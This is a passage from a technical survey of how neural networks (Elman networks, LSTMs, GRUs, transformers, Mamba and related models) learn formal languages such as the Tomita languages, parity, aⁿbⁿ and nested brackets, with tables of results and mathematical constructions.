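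Anselmi's adder is small enough to check. He adjusted the trained weights slightly by hand and proved that the resulting network adds numbers of any length correctly. In one version, the next step depends on the two hidden units only through

Z = −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂

If S is the number of 1s in the next pair of digits, the new hidden values are

h₁ = tanh(Z + 0.25S − 0.7)

h₂ = tanh(−8.75Z − 2.25S + 3.5)

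and the network writes a 1 if 4h₁ + h₂ + 1 is positive. One can use the values of Z from −0.06 to 0.01 as the region for "no carry" and those from 0.20 to 0.30 as the region for "carry 1". The table shows where each input takes them.

| Region | After 00 | After 01 or 10 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry: −0.06 to 0.01 | −0.010 to 0.007 | −0.049 to −0.040 | 0.212 to 0.274 |
| Carry 1: 0.20 to 0.30 | −0.051 to −0.024 | 0.213 to 0.280 | 0.210 to 0.248 |

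Every range lies inside the region that the rules of addition require, with some margin, and the written digit is correct throughout. Slightly different weights would therefore also work. But the proof covers only the adjusted weights, and the evidence for the original trained networks comes from tests.

Blair and Pollack's network for language 4 meets the same standard from epoch 372, as far as one can check on a grid. Their networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 do not, although they classify all their training strings correctly. For most of the other trained networks, researchers have reported accuracy up to some length and an extracted automaton that matches the target. These results support the narrower claim that each network behaves like its target automaton on strings of the lengths tested.

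## Why are some of these languages harder than others?

Languages 5 and 6 have repeatedly proved difficult. All of Watrous and Kuhn's networks failed to learn them, and k-means could not recover their automata from Elman networks, LSTMs or GRUs. The difficulty depends more on what the states have to record than on how many there are. Language 6 needs only three states, while the easier language 4 needs four.

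### What a machine has to remember

A strictly local language, such as Reber's, can be defined by a list of forbidden substrings of some fixed length, with markers at both ends of each string. Star-free languages form a larger class. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) defines them as the regular languages that an expression can describe using only the empty set, the empty string, single symbols, concatenation, and the operations "and", "or" and "not", without the star for repetition. Language 2 is star-free even though it is written with a star, as (10)\*, because it can also be described without one. It consists of the empty string and every string that starts with 1, ends with 0, and contains neither 00 nor 11.

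An equivalent test, which is easier to apply, is to repeat one piece of a string n times and check whether the resulting string is in the language. If the language is star-free, the answer stops changing once n is large enough. If the answer keeps cycling as n grows, a machine has to count modulo some number to recognize the language.

| Language | Class | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strictly local, width 1 | it forbids only 0 |
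| 2 | strictly local, width 2 | it forbids only 00, 11, a 0 at the start and a 1 at the end |
| 4 | strictly local, width 3 | it forbids only 000 |
| 7 | star-free, not strictly local | it forbids only 1, 0, 1, 0 in that order, with or without gaps |
| 3 | counts modulo 2 | n 1s followed by a single 0 are accepted only if n is even |
| 5 | counts modulo 2 | n 1s are accepted only if n is even |
| 6 | counts modulo 3 | n 1s are accepted only if n is a multiple of 3 |

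No fixed window width is enough to recognize language 7. For any width k, the string made up of a 1, k 0s, k 1s and a final 0 is illegal, but every window of k symbols in it also occurs in some legal string.

To classify strings in a strictly local language, a machine must store the last few symbols and whether it has already seen a violation. If it only has to predict the next symbol of valid strings, it needs just the last few symbols, which is why a table of letter pairs was enough for Reber's grammar. For language 7, a machine must store how much of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 has appeared so far, however far apart those symbols are.

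Among the three counting languages, language 3 requires counting only within a single run, while in languages 5 and 6 the symbols to count may lie anywhere in the string. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists language 3 as inside the circuit class AC⁰ and languages 5 and 6 as outside it. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of moderate size can solve with a depth that doesn't grow with the input. Such circuits can tell whether a run's length is odd or even by checking whether the positions of its two ends are odd or even, but they cannot do the same for the number of 1s scattered through a string.

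### Is it the balance of accepted and rejected strings?

In their 2018 comparison, Wang and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on how evenly a language divides strings into accepted and rejected ones. If r is the share of strings of length N that the language accepts, their measure of complexity is the value that

H = 1 + log₂(r(1 − r)) / N

approaches as N grows, leaving out lengths at which the language accepts nothing. It sorts the seven languages into three groups.

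| Languages | Accepted strings of length N | H |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7 | grow no faster than a power of N | 0 |
| 3, 4 | grow exponentially, but more slowly than 2ᴺ | between 0 and 1 |
| 5, 6 | remain a fixed share of all 2ᴺ strings | 1 |

A second measure, the average edit distance, gives the same groups. It is the average number of symbols one must flip to turn an accepted string into a rejected one or the reverse. It is 1 for languages 5 and 6. In language 5, flipping any symbol of an even-length string changes whether the string is accepted, so a network cannot ignore any of them.

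The grouping fits the extraction results, in which languages 5 and 6 were the hardest, but balance alone does not make a language hard. The set of strings that end in 1 contains exactly half of all strings at every length, which puts it in the top group with an edit distance of 1, but a machine needs only the last symbol to recognise it. The set of strings that contain only 1s, and an even number of them, falls in the bottom group, although recognising it requires counting.

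The measure also describes very long strings better than those in most experiments. At length 10, language 4 accepts 49% of strings and language 6 only 33%, so language 4 is the more balanced of the two. (The values of H that Wang and colleagues print for language 3 match the common misreading of its rule, but this does not change the language's group or its need to count.)

Languages 3 and 4 can be used to test the two explanations against each other, because they belong to the same group by balance but only language 3 requires counting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata*, describe a strictly local language as similar to language 3, which is true of its balance but not of the memory it requires.

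### Transformers fail where counting begins

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, found that LSTMs generalised perfectly on all seven Tomita languages. Transformers failed on three that are not star-free, which must have been languages 3, 5 and 6. Transformers also failed on the language of strings made of an even number of a's, scoring 0% on the harder of two test sets, while LSTMs scored 100%. That language is the unbalanced counting language from above with a different letter, so balance cannot explain the failure.

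Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023) report scores for each language in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*. They trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on longer ones. After searching over sizes, they chose a transformer with three layers of 192 units, an LSTM with two layers of 128, and a second-order network with one layer of 16. The LSTM had roughly 200,000 weights, and the second-order network had well under a thousand.

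| Language | Transformer, up to 120 symbols | Transformer, up to 400 | LSTM, up to 120 | LSTM, up to 400 | Second-order, up to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 72.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 35% | 100% | 75.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 92% | 15% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 8.5% | 100% | 61% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 0% | 98.99% | 60% | 99% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 68.5% | 98.5% |
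| 6 | 0% | 0% | 99.99% | 63.5% | 99.99% |

With strings of up to 120 symbols, the transformer scored 92% on language 4 and 9.8% on language 3. Difficulty here depends on the memory each language requires rather than its balance of accepted and rejected strings. The scores of zero are strange because the test sets contained both kinds of string, so a network that always gave the same answer would have been right some of the time. Mali and colleagues probably used a stricter measure than they describe, such as requiring a correct output after every symbol.

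The results for strings of 400 symbols fit neither explanation. At that length, the transformer failed on half the strings even for language 1, which only requires detecting a 0. Mali and colleagues attribute this to its positional encodings, the numbers that mark each symbol's position, because training never covers positions beyond the longest training string. The LSTM's scores also fell, but with no clear relation to counting, since it did worse on language 7 than on language 5.

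Whether transformers can represent parity at all is a separate question. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, treats parity as the simplest language that is not star-free, and argues that a model unable to compute it can recognise almost no other such language. Later work, summarised by Sarrof and colleagues, showed that a transformer can represent parity in principle, but only with weights at a sharp minimum of the error. Slight changes to these weights greatly increase the error, so gradient descent is unlikely to find them or stay there.

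### Recurrent networks can count but do not always learn to

The evidence on whether gated recurrent networks can learn languages 5 and 6 looks contradictory. In the 2020 study by Wang and colleagues, GRUs and LSTMs had difficulty learning language 6 even with 100 units, while a second-order network with seven units learned it well. Wang and Niepert's GRU also had 100 units and failed on both languages. But the LSTMs of Bhattamishra and colleagues learned both, and Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct automata for both from GRUs.

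The successes show that these networks can represent the languages, at least for strings of the lengths tested, so the failures must come from training. The experiments differed in ways that could affect training. The networks in the 2020 study started with weights between −0.02 and 0.02, and a network with such small weights quickly loses information about its early input. In the 2018 study, whose networks did learn their training strings, Wang and colleagues used about 30,100 weights for language 5 and 10,500 for language 6, compared with 1,220 for each of the others.

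Languages 5 and 6 are probably hard because learning them partially barely improves a network's accuracy. For language 5, a network that misses one symbol of an even-length string can do no better than guess. For language 6, a network that misses one symbol can do no better, on average, than one that rejects every string. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and almost none are available until the network tracks every symbol.

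Language 3 is easier to approximate. A network that treats a run as odd only if it is exactly one symbol long doesn't need to count, but it correctly classifies 82% of the 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols, compared with 68% for a network that rejects everything. On random strings of 100 symbols it is almost always right, because nearly all of them break both the true rule and the simplified one. That may be why recurrent networks often learn language 3 about as easily as language 4, as the balance explanation predicts. The edit distance seems to be a better guide to what networks learn in training than to what an architecture can represent.

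Star-free languages can be hard to learn too. In the 2020 study, one language banned the letters a, b, b, a, a, b, b, a in that order, however far apart, much as language 7 bans 1, 0, 1, 0. A simple recurrent network with 30 units scored 0.98 on strings of up to 25 symbols but 0.53 on strings of 26 to 50. An LSTM with 14 units scored 0.99 on both. The difficulty here was holding several facts over long gaps, which the LSTM's memory cell was designed to do. A language's memory class therefore does not predict its difficulty by itself, although the MLRegTest benchmark organises its languages by such classes.

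### Parity with a single number

Most recurrent networks are slow to train on long sequences, because each step needs the result of the one before. Linear recurrent networks, including state-space models such as Mamba, avoid this by removing the nonlinear function from the recurrence:

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

Two such steps combine into one step of the same form, so a computer can process different parts of the sequence in parallel and join the results. The multiplier A depends on the current symbol, as in a second-order network. In Mamba, A acts on each hidden unit separately, so we can study one unit at a time, as a single number h.

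For parity, B can be zero. The value h starts at 1. Each 1 in the string multiplies h by −1, and each 0 multiplies it by 1. On 10110, h becomes −1, −1, 1, −1 and −1. A negative final value means the number of 1s is odd. Sarrof and colleagues give this construction, but they print the multiplier for the symbol 0 as 0 instead of 1, which would erase the memory.

Mamba cannot use this solution because its multipliers come from an exponential function and are never negative. Sarrof and colleagues found the same restriction in every model they surveyed whose multipliers depend on the input. To see its effect, feed such a unit a run of n 1s, with a and b as its fixed values of A and B for that symbol:

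hₙ = aⁿh₀ + b(1 + a + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

If a is between 0 and 1, h moves steadily towards b/(1 − a). If a is 1 or more, h stays constant or keeps moving in one direction. It never alternates. With limited numerical precision, the network's output eventually stops changing, while the correct answer keeps switching between odd and even. Adding layers does not help, because each new layer receives input that has already settled.

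One could set a = b = 1, so that h counts the 1s, and then work out from h whether the count is odd. But Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that the count eventually exceeds the available precision, and that the output layer would have to learn a function that alternates between two values with each successive whole number.

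Sarrof and colleagues proved that models with non-negative multipliers can handle exactly the star-free languages at limited precision. These languages need only memories that each symbol either overwrites or leaves unchanged. A multiplier of 0 erases the old value so that B can write a new one, and a multiplier of 1 keeps it. Four layers with one such memory each are enough for language 7. The first memory switches on when a 1 appears. The second switches on at a 0 if the first is already on, the third at a 1 if the second is on, and the fourth at a 0 if the third is on. The network rejects the string if the fourth is on at the end.

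The proof of the general result uses a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks every automaton for a star-free language into a series of such memories. The result covers what these models can represent but does not guarantee that training finds the solution.

### Negative multipliers and rotations

Grazzi and colleagues extended the limit on parity to networks whose hidden units interact, so that A is a full matrix. Such a network cannot compute parity for strings of arbitrary length if the eigenvalues of A are all real and non-negative in every layer. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales vectors that stay on the same line when it is applied.

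DeltaNet, a network of this kind, uses matrices of the form

A = I − βkkᵀ

where I leaves the hidden state unchanged, k is a vector of length 1 and β is between 0 and 1. In the direction of k, the matrix multiplies by 1 − β, which is never negative. If β can go up to 2, the multiplier can reach −1, and A becomes a reflection that reverses the direction of k.

Grazzi and colleagues made the corresponding change to Mamba and trained it to compute parity on strings of up to 40 symbols. On strings of 40 to 256 symbols, the version with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 performed at chance, while the version with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 was perfect. They also trained modified language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. These predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals, and the modified DeltaNet was better on code and mathematics. Stable training apparently had not required restricting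 the eigenvalues to positive numbers.

Language 5 needs two numbers, one that changes sign on each 1 and another that changes sign on each 0. For language 3, one number changes sign on each 1 and resets to +1 on each 0, and a separate memory records whether an odd run of 1s has ended.

For language 6, changes of sign are not enough, because the hidden state must return to its starting point after three 1s but not after one or two. Repeated multiplication by a real number cannot do this, since the only real number whose cube is 1 is 1 itself, but a rotation by 120 degrees in two dimensions can. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo 3 requires matrices that are not triangular, meaning that some units must influence each other. A rotation matrix is one example, and it is the product of two reflections. Grazzi and colleagues also proved that networks using products of several DeltaNet-style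 matrices, each with eigenvalues from −1 to 1, can represent every regular language.

### Choosing transitions from a tree

*Yggdrasil* (Santoni, 2026) tested how far recent networks use these possibilities. The Yggdrasil network stores many transition matrices in each layer and looks one up at every step. A binary tree selects the matrix through a short series of comparisons, based on the current symbol and the state of the layer below. Since the choice never depends on the layer's own past, the recurrence is still linear once the matrices are chosen, and the network can train in parallel.

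Santoni trained each network on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols, tested it on lengths from 40 to 256, and reported whichever of three runs did best on separate validation data. In cycle navigation, the network must track a position on a ring of five places, which is like language 6 but with five places instead of three. In the reordering task, it must give the final order of five objects after a series of rearrangements.

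| Network | Parity | Cycle navigation | Reordering five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| LSTM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Transformer | 0.506 | 0.238 | 0.010 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.569 | 0.650 | 0.010 |
| DeltaProduct, 4 reflections | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.935 |
| PD-SSM | 0.807 | 0.986 | 0.009 |
| Yggdrasil | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

Mamba-2 was close to chance on parity, as the theory of Sarrof and colleagues predicts. DeltaProduct multiplies several DeltaNet-style matrices at each step. Cycle navigation requires a rotation by 72 degrees, which two reflections can produce. DeltaProduct had four, so it could represent the solution, but training did not find it, and the network scored only 0.684. It did much better on the reordering task, even though that task is harder, with 120 possible states instead of five.

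Of the networks in the comparison that train in parallel, only Yggdrasil solved all five of Santoni's tasks, which also included modular arithmetic and a restricted version of the reordering task. Its accuracy fell to chance on both reordering tasks when Santoni removed the rotations, and on modular arithmetic when the tree received only the current symbol. The GRU and LSTM also solved all five tasks with far simpler designs, but they have to train one step at a time.

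### Learning the state from reward alone

In all these experiments, the network received correct answers during training. Allchin (2026) gave networks much less information in *When Does Reward Teach State?*. An agent watches a string grow symbol by symbol. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the next symbol, and otherwise the symbol is random. The string drives an automaton whose state the agent never sees, and the agent receives a reward only if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

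Two of the tasks differ only in the memory they require. In one, the agent has to finish with an even number of 1s, so it must keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even. In the other, the last symbol has to be a 0, so the agent can choose 0 every time. Both automata have two states and accept half of all strings. The best possible agent wins 75% of the time in either task, because it always succeeds if it controls the last symbol and succeeds half the time if it doesn't.

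Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, reached 97% of the best possible score on the last-symbol task. On parity, they reached about 80% in runs with smaller training batches, compared with 67% for random play. A weaker method, A2C, did no better than random on parity even with five times its usual training. Tomita's language 4, which forbids three 0s in a row, was also easy, although its automaton has four states.

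Allchin's explanation is that in parity, no symbol leads two different states to the same state, so an early choice still affects the final state. But a single random symbol later on makes even and odd equally likely, so the reward no longer shows whether the early choice was good. If later choices don't respond to what has happened, a choice made ten steps before the end affects the expected reward only if the agent controls all ten remaining steps, which happens about once in a thousand episodes.

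In a permutation automaton, every symbol leads different states to different states. Of the seven Tomita automata, only those for languages 5 and 6 are of this type, because the other five have trap states that absorb strings from other states. Allchin trained GRUs with 128 units on 153 new random automata with three to seven states, then tried to read each automaton's state from the hidden units with a linear classifier. The test counted as failed if the classifier achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always choosing the most common state.

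Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed this test, compared with 20 of the other 50. A permutation automaton is therefore more likely to fail, but not certain to. With five times the usual training, even A2C learned to steer a permutation automaton that checks whether a binary number is divisible by 3. In all 153 cases, a GRU that was given the correct state during training could represent it, so the failures came from what the agents learned from reward.

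## Can recurrent networks learn to count and to nest?

Reber's grammar and Tomita's seven languages are all regular. But no finite automaton can check whether two runs of symbols are equally long, or whether brackets are properly nested.

The language aⁿbⁿ contains the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, in which a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's. No finite automaton can recognise it. If an automaton has k states, then two of the k + 1 strings a, aa, aaa and so on must lead to the same state. If these two have lengths i and j, the automaton gives the same answer for aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ, although only aⁱbⁱ belongs to the language. The same argument applies to balanced brackets, with an opening bracket for a and a closing one for b.

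The language aⁿbⁿ and the language of balanced strings with two kinds of brackets are both context-free, so a machine can recognise them with finitely many states and a stack, an unlimited pile of symbols that it can read and change only at the top. For aⁿbⁿ, the stack serves only as a counter that goes up with each a and down with each b. With two kinds of brackets, the order of the symbols in the stack also matters, since a string such as ([)] has the right number of each bracket but closes them in the wrong order.

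No finite set of test strings can prove that a network counts without limit. Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that an automaton with 22 states can accept exactly the strings aⁿbⁿ with n from 0 to 10. Two more states are enough for each further value of n. Strings longer than any in training are again the better test, because an automaton that accepts only the training lengths would reject them.

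### Elman's sentences with relative clauses

Elman (1991) trained a simple recurrent network on a small English-like language with nested clauses in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*. The vocabulary had ten nouns, twelve verbs, "who" and a full stop. Elman gives the total as 23 items, but his grammar lists 24. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number. "Chase" and "feed" needed an object, "see" and "hear" could take one, and "walk" and "live" could not. Relative clauses could contain further relative clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". The verbs here come in the reverse order of their subjects, so matching verbs to subjects is like matching nested brackets of two kinds, singular and plural.

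The network had 70 hidden units and had to predict the next word. The input code did not mark which words were nouns or which were plural. Elman used four sets of 10,000 sentences and trained the network five times on each. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from zero in the first set to 25%, 50% and 75% in the next three. The longest sentence had 16 words.

Elman compared the network's outputs on new sentences with how often each word had followed the same beginning. The average cosine between the two was 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match. This probably understates how well the network did, because such frequencies are unreliable for long sentences, many of which occur only once. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, calculated the exact probabilities for a similar grammar. Frequencies from about 250,000 sentences had a cosine of only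 0.934 with the exact values, while their trained networks reached 0.992.

After "boys who mary chases", Elman's network predicted a main verb that agreed with "boys", even though the singular "mary chases" came in between. It also did not predict an object for "chases", because "boys" already fills that role.

To find out how the network kept track of whether the subject was singular or plural, Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most. He compared two sentences that were not in the training data, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Along the second component, the hidden states differed from the first word through "who boys chase", then converged at the main verb, even though the input there was "chases" in one sentence and "chase" in the other. A leftover trace of the first word would not be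 expected to disappear just when it stopped being useful, so this is fairly good evidence that the network stored the subject's number to predict the matching verb. Elman did not alter that component to see whether the predicted verb changed.

Along two other components, a relative clause followed the same path as a main clause but slightly displaced, and each deeper clause was displaced further. The displacement became unreliable after about three levels. This affected sentences in which one clause interrupts another, because the network still needed the outer subject after the interruption. It mattered less in sentences such as "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", where each clause is complete before the next begins. The network thus handled shallow nesting, as a large enough finite automaton also could.

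### Does training have to start with simple sentences?

Elman had introduced the four stages because the network failed when trained on the full language from the start. *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993) focuses on this failure, which recurred with different starting weights, architectures and learning rates. The network sometimes got the main verb right but failed on a subject and verb inside a relative clause, even when they were next to each other.

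The network also succeeded on the full language if it began with a limited memory. Elman reset the copied activations to 0.5 after every third or fourth word, then lengthened the interval in stages until he stopped resetting them. He thought both methods led the network to learn word classes and number from short stretches of text, which made the longer dependencies easier to find. He suggested that young children's limited memory might help them learn language in the same way.

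Elman did not think starting small always helps. A network trained on the parity of two digits using only 00, 01 and 10 usually learns to answer 1 whenever either digit is 1. It then fails to adapt when 11 is added to the training data, because gradient descent can only change the network's current solution in small steps.

Rohde and Plaut trained networks on sentences and could not reproduce the benefit of starting with simple ones. They used the same layout of units and made the language more like English by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs. For example, only humans could walk something, and it had to be a dog. In some versions, these limits also applied between a relative clause and the noun it described, so the words in the clause helped to predict that noun. They trained 240 networks, and starting with simple sentences did not give better results in any of the six versions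 of the language. The advantage of starting with the full language grew as the clauses became more informative.

They then tried to construct cases in which starting small would help. The table shows the average error per word (lower is better).

| What a relative clause reveals about its noun | Sentences with relative clauses | Full language from the start | Simple sentences first |
|---|---|---|---|
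| nothing, not even number | 75% | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| number only | 100% | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| number and meaning | 100% | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| nothing, not even number | 100% | 0.105 | 0.064 |

Only the last row shows a clear benefit, and its language is very unlike English. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) found that limited memory was also unnecessary and became a hindrance as the language became more like English.

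Elman's training settings probably explain much of his failure with the full language. His weights started between −0.001 and 0.001. As in the untrained Reber networks, such small weights quickly erase earlier input. With 70 hidden units, each new word before training leaves at most 1.75% of any difference between two hidden states, so after two words the network has almost no trace of the subject. Rohde and Plaut started with weights between −1 and 1. When they switched to settings like Elman's, the squared error rose from 0.004 to 0.088 when training used the full language from the start, and to 0.107 when it began with simple sentences. Starting small still did not help, so it remains unclear why it worked for Elman.

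### Counting with two fixed points

A network can store a count as a distance. Suppose a distance d starts at 1, each a halves it, and each b doubles it. On aaabbb, d goes through ½, ¼, ⅛, ¼, ½ and 1. It returns to 1 exactly when the number of b's equals the number of a's.

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, found a similar mechanism in a network with two hidden units. The activation of one unit oscillated in smaller and smaller swings during the a's, and that of the other in larger and larger swings during the b's. Wiles and Elman had expected a unit whose activation rose steadily with each a. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, analysed this kind of solution as a dynamical system.

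In an example described by Wiles and colleagues, each *a* brings the hidden state closer to an attracting fixed point, multiplying the remaining distance by about −0.775. The first *b* moves the state near a different fixed point, which repels it, and each further *b* multiplies its distance from that point by about −1.36. Because both factors are negative, the state alternates between the two sides of each fixed point. After the last *b*, the state crosses a threshold and the network predicts the *a* that begins the next string.

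The two rates must match closely. Since 0.775 × 1.36 = 1.054, the state ends up about 5% further from the fixed point each time n increases by one. The threshold must separate the last b from all earlier ones. Because the state alternates, the b just before the last falls on the other side of the fixed point, so the closest one on the same side is two steps before the last, at a distance smaller by a factor of 1.36² = 1.85. One threshold can therefore work for about twelve consecutive values of n before the drift becomes too large, compared with only six without the alternation. That may be why Wiles and colleagues found that networks whose states stay on one side usually generalise less well. Both estimates treat the network as linear, which is accurate only near the fixed points.

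Networks have difficulty learning such a match and easily lose it with further training. Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks on strings with n up to 11. After two million symbols, four could handle n = 12, and one of these could handle n = 18. After three million, none could go beyond 11. To count far, a network needs one factor just below 1 in size and the other just above it, so both are close to the bifurcation where a fixed point changes from attracting to repelling. A small change in the weights can cross that boundary, as it did in Pollack's parity network. Wiles and Elman extended the range to n = 85 by adjusting the weights by hand, so the architecture can represent much better solutions than training found.

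Wiles and colleagues argue that such networks have learned a non-regular language, even though limited precision makes them fail on long strings. An automaton needs 100 states to match a network that is correct up to n = 49, while two fixed points with matching rates explain both the same behaviour and why it extends beyond the training strings. But Casey's theorem still applies. With a contraction of 0.775, only 1% of the original distance remains after 18 a's, so noise of that size would erase the count. The network is best described as an approximate counter with a limited range.

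### Nesting brackets inside one number

With two kinds of brackets, a network has to store their order as well as their number. A single number x between 0 and 1 can do this, much like the Cantor-set system described earlier. Let x = ½ stand for an empty stack and use the following rules:

- on ( : x′ = x/3
- on [ : x′ = x/3 + 2/3
- on ) : x′ = 3x, allowed only if x is at most 1/3
- on ] : x′ = 3x − 2, allowed only if x is at least 2/3

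For the string ([]), x goes from 0.5 to 0.167, then to 0.722, then back to 0.167 and 0.5. For ([)], the closing round bracket arrives when x is 0.722, so the system rejects the string.

Each open bracket makes the differences that encode the earlier ones three times smaller, so a number with 24 binary digits of precision can store about 15 open brackets. If noise can move x by 0.01 in either direction, the system cannot reliably distinguish the kinds of bracket four levels down, because the gap between them is only about 0.012. Such a limit would explain why the encoding of depth in Elman's network faded after about three levels.

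Recurrent networks can learn at least simple forms of counting and nesting. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, Rodriguez and Wiles (1997) trained a network on a simple palindrome language, in which the second half of a string mirrors the first. The network learned to count in a way that depended on the symbol, and to copy and store the counts. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extends this result to a range of tasks.

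### Counters in LSTM cells

An LSTM cell can count more directly because it updates its state by addition, so it can add 1 for each a and subtract 1 for each b. The steps stay the same size however long the string is, so telling 500 from 501 is no harder than telling 5 from 6. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a counter with steps of 1 is exact up to about 16.8 million.

Gers and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, reported that LSTMs outperformed earlier networks on context-free languages and learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ. That language is not context-free, because a machine with one stack uses it up comparing the a's with the b's and has nothing left to compare with the c's. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, tested how far such networks generalise. The table combines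 their figures with those of Wiles and Elman and of Wiles and colleagues.

| Network | Language | Largest n in training | Correct up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | aⁿbⁿ | 11 | 18 (best network) |
| Simple recurrent network, hill-climbing | aⁿbⁿ | 42 | 49 |
| Pollack's second-order network | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 10 | 12 (8% of trials) |
| LSTM | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 10 | 28 on average, 52 at best |
| LSTM | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 40 | 500, the longest tested |
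| LSTM with Kalman filter | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 10 | 434 on average, 2,743 at best |

The LSTMs trained on strings of the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ had only two memory cells. Gers and colleagues found that one cell generally compared the a's with the b's while the other compared the b's with the c's. Training with a Kalman filter, which takes earlier errors into account when it changes the weights, needed only about 2,000 strings, though each string took about 23 times as much computation as with gradient descent. With a different setting, one network was correct up to n = 10,000.

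Learned counters are still not exact. The forget gate is a sigmoid unit, so it never quite reaches 1. If it stays at f and the cell adds 1 at every step, the state approaches 1/(1 − f) instead of growing without limit. At f = 0.99, the limit is 100, and the state grows more slowly as it gets closer. This error is barely noticeable on short training strings, which may be why training up to n = 40 gave much better results than training up to n = 10.

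A GRU cannot count in this way. It computes

hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · uₜ

where the gate zₜ lies between 0 and 1 and the new value uₜ lies between −1 and 1. The result is an average of the two, so the hidden state also stays between −1 and 1. To count to 1,000, the GRU would have to fit 1,000 distinguishable values into that range, and a higher limit would require smaller steps. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav drew this distinction between the two architectures in 2018. With finite precision, an LSTM can use a cell as a counter and a GRU cannot.

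### Searching for the shortest network

Ordinary training does not favour an exact counter. Suppose the training strings for aⁿbⁿ stop at n = 40. A network that predicts b with probability 1 after the fortieth a fits these strings slightly better than one that follows the true rule, which still allows another a. Gradient descent also does not favour a weight of exactly 1 over one of 0.997 if both fit the sample equally well.

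Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the usual training error with a measure that includes the complexity of the network. In its general form, minimum description length chooses the network with the smallest value of

bits needed to write down the network + Σ −log₂ p(next symbol)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the symbol that actually comes next. The sum is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the help of the network's predictions.

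Both terms can favour exact counting. An automaton that memorises every length up to N needs 2N + 2 states, so its description grows with N, while a counter's description stays the same size. A weight of 1 also takes fewer bits to write down than one with many decimal places. If a network gives each b that is certain to come next a probability of 0.99 instead of 1, it wastes about 0.0145 bits each time, or 1,450 bits over 100,000 b's. Avoiding this waste can justify a slightly larger network that predicts exactly.

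Lan and colleagues' networks learned aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿb²ⁿ, aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ and addition, often with 100% accuracy. They were small enough for the researchers to understand how they worked and to prove them correct for inputs of any length. These proofs have to treat the counter as an ideal number, because a real computer can store only a limited number of digits. None of the LSTM results above includes such a proof.

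Gradient descent cannot minimise description length directly, because the length changes in jumps as connections appear or disappear. Successes with small networks therefore do not show that minimising description length would work for large ones. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) applies minimum description length to the more general gap between what networks can represent in theory and what they learn in practice.

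## How good are these grammars as benchmarks?

The Reber grammar and the Tomita languages are useful for checking a method against a known answer, but they are poor tests for ranking networks. They are very small, and researchers often use different training and test strings for the same named grammar or language, and sometimes give different rules for it.

### Small automata and rare strings

Tomita's largest automata have five states, Reber's grammar needs seven, and the embedded version needs fifteen. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (1998), called Tomita's set tiny and complained that it was hard to tell from results on it whether a method would scale. Some researchers therefore add larger, random automata. Weiss and colleagues used ones with 10 states and three-letter alphabets, and *DeepDFA* used ones with 10 to 30 states.

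Accepted strings can also be very rare. Language 1 contains only 11 of the 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols, so a network that rejects everything scores 99.5%. One of Watrous and Kuhn's networks scored 99.9% despite learning a wrong rule. It rejected runs of nine and ten 1s, which were not in its training list, and the automaton they extracted from it accepted only short runs.

The F1 score is stricter here because it gives no credit for correct rejections:

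F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

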